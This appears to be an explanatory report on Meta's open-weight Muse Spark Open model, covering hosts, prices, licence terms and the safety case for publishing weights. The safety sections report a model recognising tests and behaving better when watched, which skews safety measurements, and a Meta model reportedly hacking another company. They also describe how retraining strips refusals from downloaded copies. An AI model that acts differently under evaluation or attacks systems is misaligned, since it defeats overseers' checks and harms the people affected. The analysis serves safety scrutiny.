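Hugging Face had counted 402 downloads and 296 likes by the morning of 16 October, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed*. That was less than a day after the release. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than complete copies, and a host that downloads the weights once can serve thousands of customers.

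### Hosts and routers

Most people will use the model through an API and pay by the token. Meta names seven companies that offer this: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Six are hosts, also called inference providers, which run the model on machines they own or rent. The seventh, OpenRouter, is a router, which forwards each request to a host and returns the answer. HostFleet's *OpenRouter vs Together vs Groq vs Fireworks vs Cerebras* (2026) points out that a request sent to OpenRouter often ends up at one of the companies people compare it with.

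Together and Fireworks use graphics processors, while Groq designs its own chips, which keep the weights in on-chip memory. This memory is far faster than a graphics processor's separate memory, but far smaller. Groq's first-generation chip has about 230 megabytes, so the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open would fill more than 2,100 chips. Groq can therefore serve a single user very quickly, but it tends to host only a few large models because each one requires so much hardware.

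A router is useful when hosts are unreliable, as they often are just after a release. On 16 October, Fireworks had an uptime of 86.1 percent for this model and Nebius had 87.4 percent. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once less than 2 percent of the time, and a router that switched between them would prevent most interruptions. But the customer's data may go to any host on the list, and each host has its own rules on storing it. OpenRouter lets customers exclude hosts.

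### Prices

The hosts charge identical prices for new input and for output. The table shows the terms on 16 October, in dollars per million tokens. An empty cell means the host listed nothing.

| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Context limit | Number format | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | 1.05 million | 4-bit | 100% |
| Fireworks | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | 1.05 million | | 86.1% |
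| Modal | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | 1 million | | 100% |
| Nebius | $1.25 | | $4.25 | 1.05 million | 4-bit | 87.4% |
| Together | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | 1.05 million | | 93.9% |

Groq was not on the list, and there were no measured speeds yet. The listed maximum output was 943,718 tokens, which is exactly 90 percent of the context window and looks more like a default setting than a tested limit. Two Mac Studios would take more than ten hours to generate an answer of that length.

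The entry for Nebius is missing, so it may not offer a discount for cached input. Without one, the input for the 48-turn agent session described earlier would cost more than six times as much as it would with the discount.

The prices seem to have been stable. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, found the same three figures at Together, Fireworks and OpenRouter later in October. In November, *Open-weight models, wholesale prices*, from Doubleword, which is not on Meta's list of hosts, also listed $1.25 and $4.25. Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026) concludes that each host sets its own price, since Meta's announcement doesn't mention prices. But if the hosts were competing freely, at least one would probably have charged less.

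Doubleword's prices suggest that Meta may get part of the money. Doubleword charges about a third less for its slower batch service on every other model, but gives no discount on Muse Spark Open. It also charges only $0.38 for input and $1.65 for output on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more active parameters than Meta's model and should cost at least as much to run per token. A per-token fee to Meta, or a minimum price in the hosting agreements, would explain both facts. A court filing in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta*, made public in 2025, showed that Meta received a share of the revenue from some companies that hosted Llama. However, Meta hasn't published the agreements for Muse Spark Open, and hosts may have just copied the price of Meta's own API.

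The lack of a batch discount weakens the model's main advantage over GLM 5.3, its low cost per task. Doubleword's batch prices for GLM are $0.70 and $2.20, roughly half what it charges for Meta's model. For work that can wait, GLM's cost per task would fall from $2.01 to about $1, close to Muse Spark Open's $0.84.

The closed Muse Spark 1.3 is another option for customers who only want an API. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, Meta sells it at the same prices that the open model's hosts charge. Meta reports that 1.3 uses about 25 percent fewer tokens than 1.2, the open model's parent, so it may be cheaper for the same job. Meta's much lower prices for customers who let it use their data also apply to 1.3, but those customers are limited to 100 requests per minute instead of 3,000.

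Only Meta supplies Muse Spark 1.3, so OpenRouter sends every request for it to Meta. At the same price, the open model is worth choosing for customers who want to be able to change hosts, keep using the same weights for years, or eventually run a version they have trained themselves.

### How the same weights can behave differently

Two hosts that start from the same download can produce different programs if they run the model at different precision. Suppose the model is writing a loop over a list of n items and has to choose between `i < n`, which is correct, and `i <= n`, which reads past the end of the list. A language model gives every possible next token a score. On a host that uses 16-bit weights, the correct symbol scores 7.10 and the wrong one 7.06. On a host that uses 4-bit weights, rounding errors change those scores to 7.05 and 7.08. If both hosts always pick the highest-scoring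 token, only the 16-bit host writes a correct loop.

Everything after that point can differ too, since the model bases each new token on the earlier ones. At the second host, the tests fail and the agent spends a few more turns finding out why. Most token choices aren't this close, but if rounding changed only one choice in a thousand, a session with 24,000 output tokens would contain about 24 changed choices. Most of these would be harmless, such as a different variable name, and some would happen to be improvements.

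Baseten and Nebius say they use a 4-bit format. The other three hosts in the table don't list a format. Hosts also choose the software that turns the model's tool calls into structured requests, the default reasoning effort, and the maximum answer length. A prompt of 1,020,000 tokens would fit at four of the five hosts but would exceed Modal's limit if Modal enforces exactly one million tokens.

Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, which compares hosts for older models, shows how much hosts can vary. It lists speeds that include 20 tokens per second at Together and 271 at Groq, and only some hosts support tool calls. Groq is listed as supporting tool calls but not structured output, in which the host forces the answer into a format that the customer's program can read.

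To check whether a host has set up the model well, a developer can run the same 50 or 100 tasks several times each on that host and on a second one. A benchmark score published by Meta doesn't show this, because Meta measured its own setup.

### The terms of the Muse Model License

Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms", which allow "many developers" to use the model for free. Riley gives the main provisions:

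- Developers pay no fee to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over a 12-month period.
- Products built on the model have to show the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

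The hosting rule applies only if a company meets both conditions. A manufacturer with $50 billion in revenue doesn't need an agreement to use the model in its own offices, and neither does a new host with $3 million in revenue that sells access to it. As Riley describes the rule, it counts all of a company's revenue, not just what the company earns from the model, so a web-hosting company with $500 million in sales would need an agreement before selling any tokens.

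A company that sells only access to the model could sell 10 trillion tokens in a year before reaching the $20 million threshold, if customers send three input tokens for every output token and a million tokens therefore bring in an average of $2. But it would then have to negotiate with Meta from a weak position, because its whole business would already depend on the model.

The rule is least clear for software that runs in the cloud. An accounting program that uses the model to explain invoices is the company's own software, so it is presumably free. A chat window that only passes questions to the model looks much more like a hosted service. Many products fall between these two, and their makers need the licence's exact definition.

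Fine-tuned versions almost certainly fall under the same terms. Otherwise a cloud company could train the weights for a few minutes, call the result a new model and ignore the hosting rule. Llama's licences also required anyone distributing a derived model to begin its name with "Llama". Riley mentions only the label for Muse Spark Open, but the licence may also have a naming rule, so it is worth checking before publishing a fine-tuned version.

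Digital Matters adds that Meta doesn't intend the model for people under 18. This rules out using it in a homework helper or a children's game, or at least makes doing so risky. A company making such a product could use Glimmer, whose licence doesn't limit who may use it.

### A hobbyist, a bank and a cloud company

A hobbyist who accepts the licence can download the weights and change them as she likes. If she gives her friends an app based on the model, she has to include the label. She owes Meta nothing even if she sells the app, as long as she is selling software and not access to the model. Few hobbyists have the hardware to run the model themselves, but a 48-turn coding session through a hosting provider costs about $0.85.

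A large bank that wants the model to help its programmers doesn't need a separate agreement. Although the bank earns billions, its employees are the only users, so it isn't selling a hosted service. It may not need the label either, if an internal tool doesn't count as a product, but adding one is easy.

The ban on critical infrastructure is a bigger problem for the bank, because the US government lists financial services as one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The licence probably has a narrower meaning, but if it followed that list, the bank could hardly use the model. Llama's usage policy, for comparison, prohibited the operation of critical infrastructure, which would cover an agent that runs a payment system but probably not one that fixes the staff holiday calendar. Writing code for the payment system is a borderline case, which the bank's lawyers should settle before the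 programmers start.

If the bank uses a host instead of its own machines, it also has to accept the host's terms. IntuitionLabs, which advises companies on AI, warns against confusing those terms with the licence for the weights. For example, Meta licenses Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but someone who tries it through NVIDIA's website also agrees to NVIDIA's trial terms and Open Model Agreement.

The cloud company wants to resell access to thousands of customers and has far more than $20 million in revenue, so it must first reach an agreement with Meta. Meta can ask for money, set conditions or refuse. The company could instead rent out machines on which customers install the weights themselves. Each customer would then be running its own copy, and most would owe nothing. The licence's definition of a hosted service again determines how convenient the company could make this, for example whether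 it could offer a button that installs the model.

### Open weights, open source and permissive licences

An open-weight model's licence largely determines whether the model is also open source. The non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the most widely accepted definition of open-source software since 1998. Under that definition, a licence must, among other things, allow free redistribution and modified versions, and must not discriminate against any group of people or field of activity. A ban on military use or a special rule for hosting companies breaks the last condition.

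In October 2024, the OSI published a separate definition for AI systems. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also provide the parameters, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Muse Spark Open fails both the licence and training-data requirements, since its licence doesn't grant all of these freedoms and Meta hasn't described the data in nearly enough detail.

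A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with the work, including selling it and using it in closed products, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The best-known examples are MIT and Apache 2.0, which also grants the right to use the contributors' patents. The OSI has approved both. Glimmer therefore has an open source licence, but to count as open source AI it would also have to meet the OSI's requirements on data and code.

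Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta never gave Llama a licence as permissive as Glimmer's Apache 2.0. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, and everyone had to follow an acceptable use policy. Apache 2.0 has neither condition. Muse Spark Open, released two months after Glimmer, has a licence closer to Llama's.

The table compares licence terms, using well-known models from 2025 for the Chinese companies. Their newest models may have different terms, so users should check the licence that comes with the weights.

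| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Label required | Bans on particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Llama community licence | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | MIT | Nobody | No | No |
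| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Nobody | Only for very large products | No |

Kimi K2's one extra condition is that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. A host of that size can still sell access without asking Moonshot. Meta's threshold is a twelfth as high, and crossing it has a much more serious consequence.

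Llama's 700-million-user limit applied only to companies that were already that large when Meta released the model, in practice a handful of direct rivals. A start-up that passed the limit later was not affected. The revenue rule for Muse Spark Open affects far more companies, but only if they sell access to the model, so for an ordinary business the new licence is no stricter on this point than Llama's.

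Some Western licences are stricter still. IntuitionLabs cites Mistral's non-production licence, which bars companies of any size from commercially supplying the models it covers without a separate licence.

### Why Meta didn't use a permissive licence again

Critics object to "Open" in the model's name because the model isn't fully open. Fernandez points out that the OSI hasn't recognised the Muse licence and that downloading the weights exposes a company to contractual risk. He recommends having a lawyer check the intended use before development begins. Chen (2026) also mentions the conditions in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

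The objection is right about open source. It matters most to hosts, defence contractors, operators of infrastructure, and people who want to study how Meta trained the model. It matters less to a company that wants a coding agent on its own servers, though even that company would benefit from a licence like MIT, which lawyers already know and can approve in minutes. Two Chinese models are ahead of Muse Spark Open on the general index and in coding, so some companies may decide that a new licence isn't worth the trouble.

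Meta's commercial interest explains most of the difference from Glimmer. Futurum Group argues that a company has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to publish a model, so the relevant cost is the revenue it gives up. Meta gave up almost no revenue by publishing Glimmer, because it was never going to earn much from an API for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Muse Spark Open is different because Meta sells access to closely related models. In July, Meta charged businesses for access to one of its AI models for the first time (Quartz, 2026), and Zuckerberg put the price at about a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for comparable models. If any cloud company could host Muse Spark Open without an agreement, competition might push its price towards the $0.38 and $1.65 that Doubleword charges for Nemotron. Meta would then have to compete with companies offering its own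 model for less than half of what Meta charges. The hosting rule prevents this while still letting developers build on the weights.

Software companies have used the same approach for years. Auditable Commercial License (2026), a site that promotes a licence of this kind, lists the Business Source License and the Elastic License among those that block competing hosted services. Developers of databases and similar tools adopted such licences after large cloud companies began selling the developers' free software as a service. The Business Source License turns into an open source licence after at most four years. If Meta had set a similar end date, hosts could have planned for the end of the restriction, but by then the model would have had little commercial value.

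Meta also hopes that the open model will bring in customers for its closed ones. Wang has said that users may start with Muse Spark Open and scale up. The next model up is Muse Wonder, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, or 3.2 and 4.7 times as much as Muse Spark Open. The move should be easy for a developer who already uses Muse Code. But only Meta can run Muse Wonder, so customers who switch to it can't choose who hosts the model or keep a copy of its weights.

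## Safety testing and the decision to publish the weights

Once Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it could no longer see what people do with the model, block their requests or withdraw it. In May 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark had triggered safety checks and was "not suitable for open sourcing". Five months later Meta published a more capable descendant of that model. Meta says that the open version has had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release, but it doesn't seem to have explained why Wang's judgement no longer applied.

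### What Meta can no longer do

On Meta's own service, a dangerous request has to get past both the model and the guardrails around it. In a hypothetical case where the model refuses 95 percent of such requests and the guardrails catch 90 percent of the rest, one request in 200 succeeds, compared with one in 20 on a downloaded copy without guardrails. After 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent on the service and 64 percent on the copy. This difference is why companies use several layers. Meta can also close an account after a few suspicious requests, but nobody monitors the downloaded copy.

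Retraining can also weaken a model's refusals. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

| Protection | Closed model on Meta's service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of pretraining | Works | Works, unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
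| Trained refusals | Work | Work until someone retrains the model |
| Guardrails around the model | Meta runs them | Only if the person running the model adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Meta's job | Only on a host's service, if the host does it |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Possible at any time | Impossible for existing copies |

Companies that host Muse Spark Open can restore some of these protections for their own customers. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends using the model inside a larger system with "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". But anyone who wants to avoid a host's guardrails can run the weights elsewhere. The licence prohibits some uses, which gives Meta grounds for legal action but doesn't prevent those uses. The open model may well refuse more than Muse Spark 1.2 would on its own, because of its extra safety training,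 and still be less safe than 1.2 on Meta's service.

The last row of the table matters most for the decision to publish. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the company can usually fix the problem for every user at once. Meta could also publish a corrected version of Muse Spark Open, but people who prefer the old version would keep it. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight models, says current rules are not equipped to handle this risk or the weakness of built-in safeguards.

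### From "not suitable for open sourcing" to open weights

Wang's statement in May was about the first Muse Spark, which Meta had launched in April. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were probably "high risk" before safeguards. It considered the remaining risk acceptable when the model ran within Meta AI, its own assistant. This would explain Wang's position if the risk was acceptable only because of protections that Meta ran on its servers.

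On 10 August Meta announced that it would release an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). When version 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would also release those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta released the open version of 1.2 on 15 October, 66 days after the announcement.

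The additional safety post-training is the only relevant change to the model that Meta has announced. It is an improvement for people who use the model as released. But it doesn't fully address the concern about the April model, because someone who wants dangerous help can retrain the weights.

Muse Spark 1.2 may also have a different base model from the April version, and Meta may have removed more of the dangerous material from the model's pretraining data. More thorough tests may have shown that the April model's abilities were less dangerous than Meta had feared. Meta also replaced or renamed its rules, applying its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April and its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework in October. A model could pass under the new rules because it is safer or because the rules are different.

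Two stronger open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, had also come out over the summer. If Meta judges a release by how much danger it adds beyond that of models people can already download, a model that failed in May could pass unchanged in October.

It is hard to choose between these explanations. Weaker abilities probably don't fully explain the model's greater safety in cybersecurity, because Meta had spent the months since April making it much better at programming. They could still fully explain it in chemistry and biology.

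### How the framework judges a release

Meta's April framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. Chemical and biological risk means that a model could help someone develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Cybersecurity risk means that it could help with attacks that cause severe damage. Loss of control means that an AI system could act against people's intentions and they couldn't stop it. For each risk, the framework lists specific catastrophic outcomes, and Meta tests whether a model could contribute to them.

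Meta's first framework, from February 2025, shows how the levels work. A model was a critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios. It was a high risk if it gave significant help towards a scenario but not enough to carry it out, and a moderate risk if it gave no significant help. Meta said it would stop developing a critical-risk model and would not release a high-risk one unless safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

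The levels therefore apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, and safeguards depend on how people access the model. In its June *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta placed the model's Contemplating mode within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold "when deployed within Meta AI", so that conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the same model anywhere else.

In July Meta began selling access to version 1.1 through an API, which let outside developers write their own instructions and connect the model to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assesses the app and the API separately and treats the API as the upper bound on risk. This is sensible for a closed model, because whatever is acceptable in the API should also be acceptable in the more restricted app.

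Before publishing a model's weights, a company has to assess what a capable and hostile person could get out of the model after changing it, rather than only what a customer could get out of it. The company can show either that the model would still lack the dangerous ability after such changes, or that the changes would be so difficult that few people could make them. Showing that the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests isn't enough.

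OpenAI tried the first approach before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The test addresses the right question, but the result partly depends on how good OpenAI's researchers were at this retraining, and somebody else might do better.

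Meta says that it evaluated Muse Spark Open for "the most severe risks" and that the model met the thresholds for release. It doesn't say in its announcement whether it tested a deliberately retrained version, or how the thresholds for open and closed releases differ. Passing the October framework is weak evidence of safety against determined misuse if the framework judges open weights by their unmodified behaviour, but much stronger evidence if it requires a test like OpenAI's.

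### Who checks Meta's judgement

In August, Zuckerberg announced a safeguard against self-interested decisions: Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Meta didn't mention a board review in its October announcement. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Still, the arrangement requires a second group to look at the evidence, which is better than leaving the decision to the executives who want to launch the product.

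The EU's AI Act may require more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model above this threshold has to evaluate its safety and report serious incidents. It is impossible to tell whether Muse Spark Open is above the threshold without knowing how many tokens Meta trained it on.

Avoiding European documentation duties is unlikely to be a major reason for publishing the weights, although Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, connects the release with the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The exemptions remove some documentation duties, but they don't apply to models with systemic risk. They are also meant for models under free and open-source licences, and the Muse Model License is not one.

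### What the tests found

Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement gives no safety scores and refers readers to the model card for details. It also promised a full evaluation report "soon", but it is unclear whether that report has appeared. In April Meta had said that its safety reports would explain its decisions, including where its tests fell short. Publishing such a report after the weights matters more than it would for a closed model, because Meta cannot take the weights back if outside experts find a serious gap in the report.

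The PyTorch team at Meta goes further and calls the model "a top open source choice for safety", but gives no comparison with other open-weight models to support this. Judging the claim would require results from the same tests on models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, all run without guardrails.

A refusal score should also be reported with the share of harmless requests the model refuses. A model can refuse 99 percent of dangerous questions about software flaws by refusing nearly every question about software flaws, which would make it useless to the people who repair them. Lambert observed that the safety training lowered the model's score on the general index by only about one point, which suggests that Meta avoided the worst of this problem. But the index contains few borderline requests, so it isn't a good measure of excessive refusal.

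The best-known outside finding comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It found that a near-launch version of the April model recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. The model often described a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta investigated further and found early evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, but it didn't consider the problem serious enough to delay the launch.

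Such awareness can make a model look safer in tests than it is in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 percent of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but only 0.1 percent of the time in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes 60 percent of tests, its measured rate will be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86 percent, less than half the true rate. Muse Spark Open has had much more training since April, which could have made the effect stronger or weaker. No comparable outside result for the open model seems to be available.

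Meta also tested the April model before launch with PropensityBench, a set of tests from the University of Maryland and Scale AI. PropensityBench gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and records whether it uses them under pressure. Meta's own scientists ran the test, so it isn't an independent evaluation, although the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes academic research as central to this kind of testing. The test is more informative about accidents than about misuse, because an agent that won't take forbidden shortcuts is safer for honest users, but someone who wants to misuse it can try to train that reluctance away.

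Accidents are a serious concern for a model built to act on its own. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Zuckerberg's essay appeared only days after a Meta model hacked another company. The incident shows that the danger extends beyond test environments, though it isn't evidence about Muse Spark Open in particular. If Muse Spark Open caused an incident, each person running a copy would have to change it or switch it off, whereas the developer of a closed model can do that for everyone.

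### Whether wide access requires published weights

Zuckerberg made the broader case for open models on 10 August in his essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that the greatest danger from very capable AI is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control it. He proposes giving it to as many people as possible so that they keep each other in check. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

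He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. He cites the current example of Hugging Face, which relied on widely available open models while dealing with a security incident.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed that open source AI is vital to keep a small elite from controlling everything.

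Equal access to a model still favours attackers, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to repair all of them. Even if the model helps both sides find a flaw on the same day, attackers can exploit it before the repair reaches everyone. If organisations take 30 days on average to install a security update, and the delays follow the usual exponential pattern, 79 percent of them are still exposed a week after the update comes out.

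Zuckerberg's partial answer is that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems early. This plan is reasonable, but it relies on defenders having an advantage rather than on everyone having the same tools. It supports publishing a model after defenders have had time to use something at least as good. Meta's timing roughly fits that, since Muse Spark 1.2 had been on sale for ten weeks before the open version came out, and several closed models were well ahead of it.

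The comparison is much worse for biology because nobody can update the human immune system within hours, as a software company can update its code. Zuckerberg suggests controlling the physical materials and speeding up the approval of new medicines, and he says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. Once weights are published, that adjustment would affect only future models.

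The essay also argues more convincingly for access to models than for publishing their weights. People can use a closed model cheaply through an app or an API, and few can afford the machines needed to run an 816-billion-parameter model. Publishing the weights makes users less dependent on Meta. A newspaper could keep using its copy if its government put pressure on Meta, and a business could do the same after Meta discontinued the model. This benefit is real but narrower than putting superintelligence in everyone's hands.

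Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves, yet Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest series, only as a closed product. That release is consistent with his warning if selling access counts as sharing, but by that standard Meta could also have kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed.

### What outside researchers gain

Meta presents open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". Researchers who have the weights can examine the numbers inside the model as it works and change them to see what happens, whereas with a closed model they can usually study only its answers. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is impossible with a closed model once the company has replaced it.

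The finding about the April model shows why this matters. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, researchers may not be able to tell from its answers alone. With the weights, they can look for the internal pattern that accompanies the recognition, suppress it, and check whether the model still behaves well. Companies can run this check on their own models, but outsiders have less reason to want a favourable result.

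The objection is that most of this research doesn't need a model this large. Many university groups could use the much smaller Muse Glimmer, and Meta could have given selected researchers access to the weights under contract. But small models don't show every behaviour of large ones, and a company that selects its researchers can exclude its critics. Publication therefore has a real benefit for research, but that benefit would justify it only if the added danger were small.

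### Models that were already public

By 15 October people could download at least five Chinese models that scored higher than Muse Spark Open on the general index. Someone looking for a capable model to misuse had stronger options, so withholding Meta's would have achieved little. On this view, the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the danger with the release minus the danger without it.

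This is probably the best argument for the release, but it is weaker than the ranking suggests because a general index doesn't measure danger. A model that ranks lower overall can still be ahead in the one skill an attacker needs. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark Open was better than its rivals at using software tools, and an automated attack consists largely of using them. It was worse at working in a terminal, which matters at least as much for an attack.

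Adoption also affects the marginal risk. Lambert expects Western models to attract many more users than Chinese models of similar quality. More users mean more legitimate benefit, but also more people developing modified versions and better software for running them. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to build on the model and thinks it is good for the model's principles to spread abroad. This fits his hope that American models will set the standard, but it also means Meta doesn't expect the benefits or the risks to stay in the United States.

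The argument can also justify a large total increase in danger if every developer uses it. If ten releases in a row each increase the danger by 5 percent over what is already public, each company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but together they have increased the danger by 63 percent. *Beyond the Binary* finds large differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard that would limit the total increase.

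### Whether the dangers are below the threshold

Publishing the weights is easier to accept if Muse Spark Open can't significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta says the model met the required thresholds, and it knows more about the model than anyone else. But Meta also wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. It started from an earlier model that it had probably considered high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Public test results for a deliberately retrained version would do more to settle the matter than any refusal score.

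A developer can try to reduce a model's dangerous abilities by removing dangerous material from its training data, instead of relying only on refusals. This may not achieve much for hacking. In a hypothetical example, an old model scores 30 percent on a hacking test and its successor would score 90 percent. Removing material about cyberattacks from the successor's training data lowers its score only to 80 percent, which is still far above the old model's.

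The new model gains 50 points over the old one with the filtering and would have gained 60 without it, so the filtering prevents only a sixth of the increase. A result like this is plausible because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. An agent that can read an unfamiliar project, form a theory about why it fails and test that theory has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Meta trained Muse Spark Open to do these things, so filtering alone would probably do little to limit its hacking ability.

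Filtering should work better in biology, because much of the danger there comes from specialised knowledge that a programming model doesn't need. Prompting also can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the pretraining data of small models protected them against later retraining on dangerous biology much better than safeguards added after pretraining did. The filtered models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt.

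Meta said in April that it had filtered the first Muse Spark's pretraining data, but the model's chemical and biological abilities still worried the company. The case for publishing Muse Spark Open is stronger on hacking risk than on biological risk, because people could already download GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Lambert ranks both models above it overall, and both did better in Meta's coding tests. The case on biological risk still depends mainly on test results from Meta.
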